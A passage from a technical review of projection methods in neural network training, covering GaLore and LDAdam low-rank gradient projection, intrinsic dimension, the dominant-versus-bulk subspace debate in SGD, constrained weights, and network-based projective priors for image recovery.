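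Thomas also uses the result to explain why studies disagree about random subspaces. *Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training* (2025) moves the subspace by random walks or jumps and restores some of the lost information from the optimiser's output. In *GaLore 2* (2025), Su, Gu and colleagues found that purely random projections made results much worse. On Thomas's account, the exact decomposition is worth computing only as far as its directions are reproducible. But a few reproducible directions can hold much of the gradient, and a random subspace misses most of them. At a quarter of full rank, it retains on average a quarter of the gradient's squared norm. *Optimal low-rank stochastic gradient estimation for LLM training* (2026) derives the random projections with the smallest error, including versions that use information about the gradient.

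The constant replacement of the subspace does harm Adam's running averages. By default, the average of squared gradients reaches back about 1,000 steps, but in Thomas's experiments GaLore changed subspace every 160. The averages therefore mix numbers from coordinate systems that no longer exist. LDAdam, an earlier method, converts them to the new coordinates and also feeds the discarded part of the gradient into later steps. Thomas compared it with GaLore on a model with one billion weights, using three random seeds:

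| Treatment of the averages | Memory of about 1,000 steps | Memory of about 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GaLore, unchanged | 22.07 | 19.28 |
| LDAdam, converted | 18.73 | 16.92 |

Both remedies lowered perplexity, and they worked best together. The comparison does not show how much of LDAdam's gain comes from the conversion and how much from the reuse of discarded gradients. With full-rank Adam, where no subspace changes, the longer memory was better.

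### How far gradient projection has scaled

Su and colleagues ran the largest published test among these studies, training a 7-billion-weight Llama model on 500 billion tokens. GaLore used rank 1,024 in a model of width 4,096. It trailed 8-bit Adam for the first 150 billion tokens, led for much of the middle of the run and finished with a comparable validation loss. GaLore's average score equalled 8-bit Adam's on language understanding and was slightly lower on commonsense reasoning (0.40 against 0.41).

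Su and colleagues also replaced the exact decomposition, which took up to 20 minutes per refresh at this size, with a randomised one that was 15 times faster and no less accurate. When they split an 8-billion-weight model across two graphics cards, GaLore needed 72.8 GB of memory per card and AdamW 77.6 GB, a saving of only about 6 per cent.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2024) report a larger gain from a related method, which keeps momentum only in a low-dimensional subspace and shares step sizes within groups of weights. Their one-billion-weight LLaMA model reached Adam's perplexity after 6.8 billion tokens instead of 13.1 billion, with over 80 per cent less optimiser memory. According to the survey in *MoARa* (2026), other successors of GaLore compress the projection matrix to four bits per number or restore full-rank updates by rescaling.

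Only one of the four premises, a computable projection, still holds for these methods. The convergence theorems of He, Pan and their colleagues assume an upper bound on curvature but no lower bound, so they guarantee that the gradient becomes small, not that the method reaches a particular solution.

### Searching in a random subspace

A second use of projection does constrain the weights. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) trains a network of $p$ weights in the form

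$$\theta=\theta_0+Qz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $Q$ is a fixed random $p\times d$ matrix and only the $d$ numbers in $z$ change. If the columns of $Q$ are orthonormal, gradient descent on $z$ is exactly projected gradient descent on a flat set. The experiment repeats training with larger and larger $d$. The smallest $d$ that reaches 90 per cent of the performance of ordinary training is the measured intrinsic dimension.

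*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) studies networks trained to solve differential equations. With only ten trainable numbers, these networks reached the same loss as the full network, although more slowly.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension without reference to training, as the smallest $d$ for which a random $d$-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. If the solutions form a flat set of dimension $s$, the intrinsic dimension is $p-s$.

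In matrix sensing, a small intrinsic dimension does not imply that $X^*$ has low rank. With 3,000 independent measurements of a 100 × 100 matrix $X^*$, the matrices that fit the data form a flat set of dimension 7,000, so the intrinsic dimension is 3,000 whether $X^*$ has rank 2 or rank 50. A random plane of dimension 3,000 meets this set in a single matrix, which fits the data perfectly but is almost certainly not $X^*$. The low-rank set is more useful than a random plane because it contains $X^*$.

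At the other extreme, suppose $X^*$ is the only acceptable solution. A random plane of any lower dimension then misses it almost surely, so the intrinsic dimension is the full 10,000. Araya and colleagues prove that the intrinsic dimension is also full for any bounded set of solutions. They therefore suggest weaker definitions, which require only a high probability of meeting the set or accept points near it. The 90 per cent threshold relaxes the experimental measure in a similar way, but that measure also depends on whether the optimiser finds a solution in the plane.

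### Does gradient descent happen in a tiny subspace?

Random planes are chosen without using the loss, but a subspace can also be chosen from the loss's curvature. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, studied classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, had about as many large eigenvalues as there were classes, and the rest were close to zero. After a short period of training, nearly all of the gradient lay in the span of the leading eigenvectors, called the dominant subspace, which changed little over hundreds of steps. With ten classes, this subspace has about ten dimensions, while the full parameter space has perhaps millions.

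Gur-Ari and colleagues drew their conclusion from a first-order calculation. A small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient $g$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$. If nearly all of $g$ lies in the dominant subspace, a step confined to that subspace should lower the loss nearly as much.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested whether the part of each update in the dominant subspace is what reduces the loss. They trained small networks on images and text until the dominant subspace held about 95 per cent of the gradient's length, then projected every later update onto it, recomputing the subspace at each step. The training loss stopped falling. When they instead kept only the rest of each update, which they call the bulk, training went as well as before. Training accuracy at the switch was only about 53 per cent in one experiment and 69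 per cent in another, so the result was not an effect of the final steps near a minimum.

Their explanation is noise, which they illustrate with the loss

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12(1000x^2+y^2).$$

At $(0.01,0.5)$ the gradient is $(10,0.5)$, so the steep direction $x$ accounts for 99.9 per cent of its length. But $x$ contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while $y$ contributes 0.125. In their example, random sampling of the data adds $\pm100y$ to the slope in $x$. With step size 0.0001, updating $x$ alone moves it to $0.009\pm0.005$, which on average raises its contribution to the loss from 0.05 to 0.053. Updating $y$ alone lowers the loss on average, though halving $y$ takes about 6,900 steps. The gradient in $x$ is large because noise keeps pushing $x$ up the sides of a narrow valley, while lasting progress comes from moving along the valley floor, in $y$.

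When Song and colleagues switched to gradients computed from all the data, the alignment with the dominant subspace disappeared almost at once, and it returned as soon as they restored random sampling. At larger step sizes, full gradients also aligned with the dominant subspace because the iterates bounced between the valley walls. Here too, the aligned part of the gradient did not reduce the loss.

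Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, prove that high-dimensional quadratic losses can have a range of step sizes in which dominant updates raise the expected loss and bulk updates lower it. In the two-dimensional example at $(0.01,0.5)$, this range runs from about 0.00008 to 0.4, so it contains the step size of 0.0001. The first-order calculation leaves out the second-order effect of noise, which is largest where the curvature is largest.

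*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) also finds this split when several machines train separately and average their weights from time to time. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the dominant part of the updates mainly affected stability, and rescaling the bulk part mainly affected speed. The dominant part is still useful, because when *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) tested training from the start with only bulk updates, the loss often diverged at larger step sizes.

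*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that training within the "bulk" makes no progress. This does not contradict the results of Song and colleagues, because the two papers define the bulk differently. In the 2024 Jacobian paper, the bulk is derived from the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial ones, and consists of directions that training leaves almost unchanged. Song and colleagues use the term for directions in which the loss has little curvature.

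The dominant subspace is almost the opposite of the low-rank set in the theory of projection. The loss has strong curvature within the subspace, as the theorems require, but a good solution lies outside it. A gradient concentrated in a few directions is therefore not evidence that the distance to the minimiser is concentrated in those directions.

### Constraining the weights

The closest counterpart of the matrix-sensing algorithm would truncate each weight matrix to rank $r$ after every step. This is possible because the constraint set and its projection are the same as in matrix sensing. However, the method assumes that a good network with low-rank weights exists and that training can find it, which is doubtful.

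The last row of the GaLore table bears on both questions, although those runs used factors instead of truncation. With $W=BA$ at half to a quarter of full rank, perplexity was roughly double that of full training for three model sizes and nine times as high for the largest, which had one billion weights. The largest model did far worse than smaller models with lower ranks, so optimisation must have failed too, and a lack of suitable low-rank solutions cannot fully explain the results. LoRA used the same ranks but added a frozen random matrix of full rank, and this alone lowered the largest model's perplexity from 142.53 to 19.21.

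These runs gave every layer of a model the same rank. *MoARa* instead divides a fixed number of parameters unevenly among the parts of the network. The low-rank assumption is more plausible in fine-tuning, where only the change in the weights needs to have low rank. Even there, Kim and colleagues found in experiments that the change had nearly full rank unless weight decay was strong enough.

Projecting onto sparse weights is easier because it only requires keeping the $s$ largest entries in magnitude, with no matrix decomposition. Iterative hard thresholding does this after each gradient step. Its guarantees for sparse vectors require restricted curvature, which nobody has established for a large network. Some fine-tuning methods, such as SIFT, keep only selected entries of the gradient. Like GaLore, they constrain the update and leave the weights dense.

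Orthogonality constraints instead prevent a layer from stretching some signals and extinguishing others. Projecting a matrix onto the set of matrices with orthonormal columns keeps its singular vectors and sets all its singular values to one, so $\mathrm{diag}(3,0.1)$ becomes the identity. Orthogonal 100 × 100 matrices still have 4,950 degrees of freedom, compared with 10,000 for unconstrained matrices, so the constraint does not provide the low dimension that recovery relies on.

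*Modular Manifolds* (Thinking Machines, 2025) proposes training under such constraints. Its method restricts each step to the tangent space of the constraint set, limits how much the step can change a layer's output, and then maps the matrix back onto the set. In matrix-sensing terms, this is a tangent-first method. Because the set is smooth, the false convergence seen with low-rank matrices cannot occur.

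DeepSeek's manifold-constrained hyper-connections constrain a much smaller part of the network. Hyper-connections carry several parallel copies of the signal from layer to layer and mix them with learned matrices. If 60 such matrices each stretched a signal by 10 per cent, together they would stretch it about 300-fold. DeepSeek requires the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. Such a matrix never stretches a signal, and neither does a product of them. Alternately rescaling the rows and columns brings a positive matrix close to this set, although the result is not generally the nearest point in the Frobenius norm. The set is convex, unlike the set of low-rank matrices, but the network's loss is not, so the set's convexity does not give a global guarantee.

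### A trained network as the projection

The fourth kind of projection is closest to the original algorithm. The task is to recover an image $\hat x$ from incomplete linear measurements $y=A\hat x+e$, where $e$ is noise. Natural images seem to occupy a small subset of the space of all pixel values. Nobody can describe this subset explicitly, but a neural network trained on examples can move an arbitrary input towards it. The network may be a denoiser or an autoencoder, which compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it.

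Joundi, Traonmilin and Newson (2025), in *Stochastic Orthogonal Regularization for deep projective priors*, analyse the iteration

$$x^{+}=P(x)-\gamma A^{\top}\bigl(A\,P(x)-y\bigr),$$

where $P$ is the network and $\gamma$ the step size. The set $\Sigma$ consists of the images that $P$ leaves unchanged. The proof needs two constants. The first, $\beta$, limits how much the network can increase the distance to a correct image:

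$$\lVert P(z)-x\rVert\le\beta\lVert z-x\rVert\qquad\text{for all }z\text{ and all }x\in\Sigma.$$

The second, $\delta$, limits the error that remains after a gradient step:

$$\lVert(I-\gamma A^{\top}A)(x_1-x_2)\rVert\le\delta\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\qquad\text{for all }x_1,x_2\in\Sigma.$$

Without noise, $x^+-\hat x$ equals $(I-\gamma A^{\top}A)(P(x)-\hat x)$. Its length is therefore at most $\delta\beta\lVert x-\hat x\rVert$, and the method converges linearly if

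$$\delta\beta<1.$$

With noise, the final error is at most $\lVert A^{\top}e\rVert/(1-\delta\beta)$.

An exact projection onto the nearest point has $\beta\le2$, by the same triangle inequality that applied to low-rank matrices, so $\delta<1/2$ is enough. If a network instead returns a point up to $\rho$ times as far from the input as the nearest point is, the bound rises to $\beta\le1+\rho$. For $\rho=1.5$, the condition becomes $\delta<0.4$.

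The limit of $1/2$ matches the threshold for matrix sensing at $r=r^*$, but this $\delta$ is much harder to make small because it measures the whole error after a gradient step, including the part that a good projection would remove. For missing pixels, with $\gamma=1$, the matrix $I-A^{\top}A$ keeps only the unobserved pixels. The condition $\delta<1/2$ then means that the unobserved pixels account for less than a quarter of the squared difference between any two images in $\Sigma$. For 3,000 Gaussian measurements of a 100 × 100 matrix, even the best step size gives a $\delta$ of about 0.88, so the theorem does not apply with $\beta=2$. Matrix-sensing proofs avoid this problem by comparing the gradient with the error only along low-rank directions, which requires an explicit description of the set.

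Ordinary training does not control $\beta$, because it trains the network only near real images. Joundi and colleagues therefore also feed the network random images $z$ during training and penalise the cosine of the angle between the output $P(z)$ and the correction $z-P(z)$. These two vectors are perpendicular for an exact projection onto a set that contains all multiples of its members. But perpendicularity alone does not make the output the nearest point. The bound on $\beta$ contains a second term, which depends on the unknown exact projection, and it is an open question whether training also keeps that term small.

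The penalty was tested on filling in missing pixels and increasing resolution, using an autoencoder for handwritten digits and a denoiser for magnetic resonance images. It made recovery faster without reducing image quality, and the results were more robust when noise was strong or many pixels were missing.
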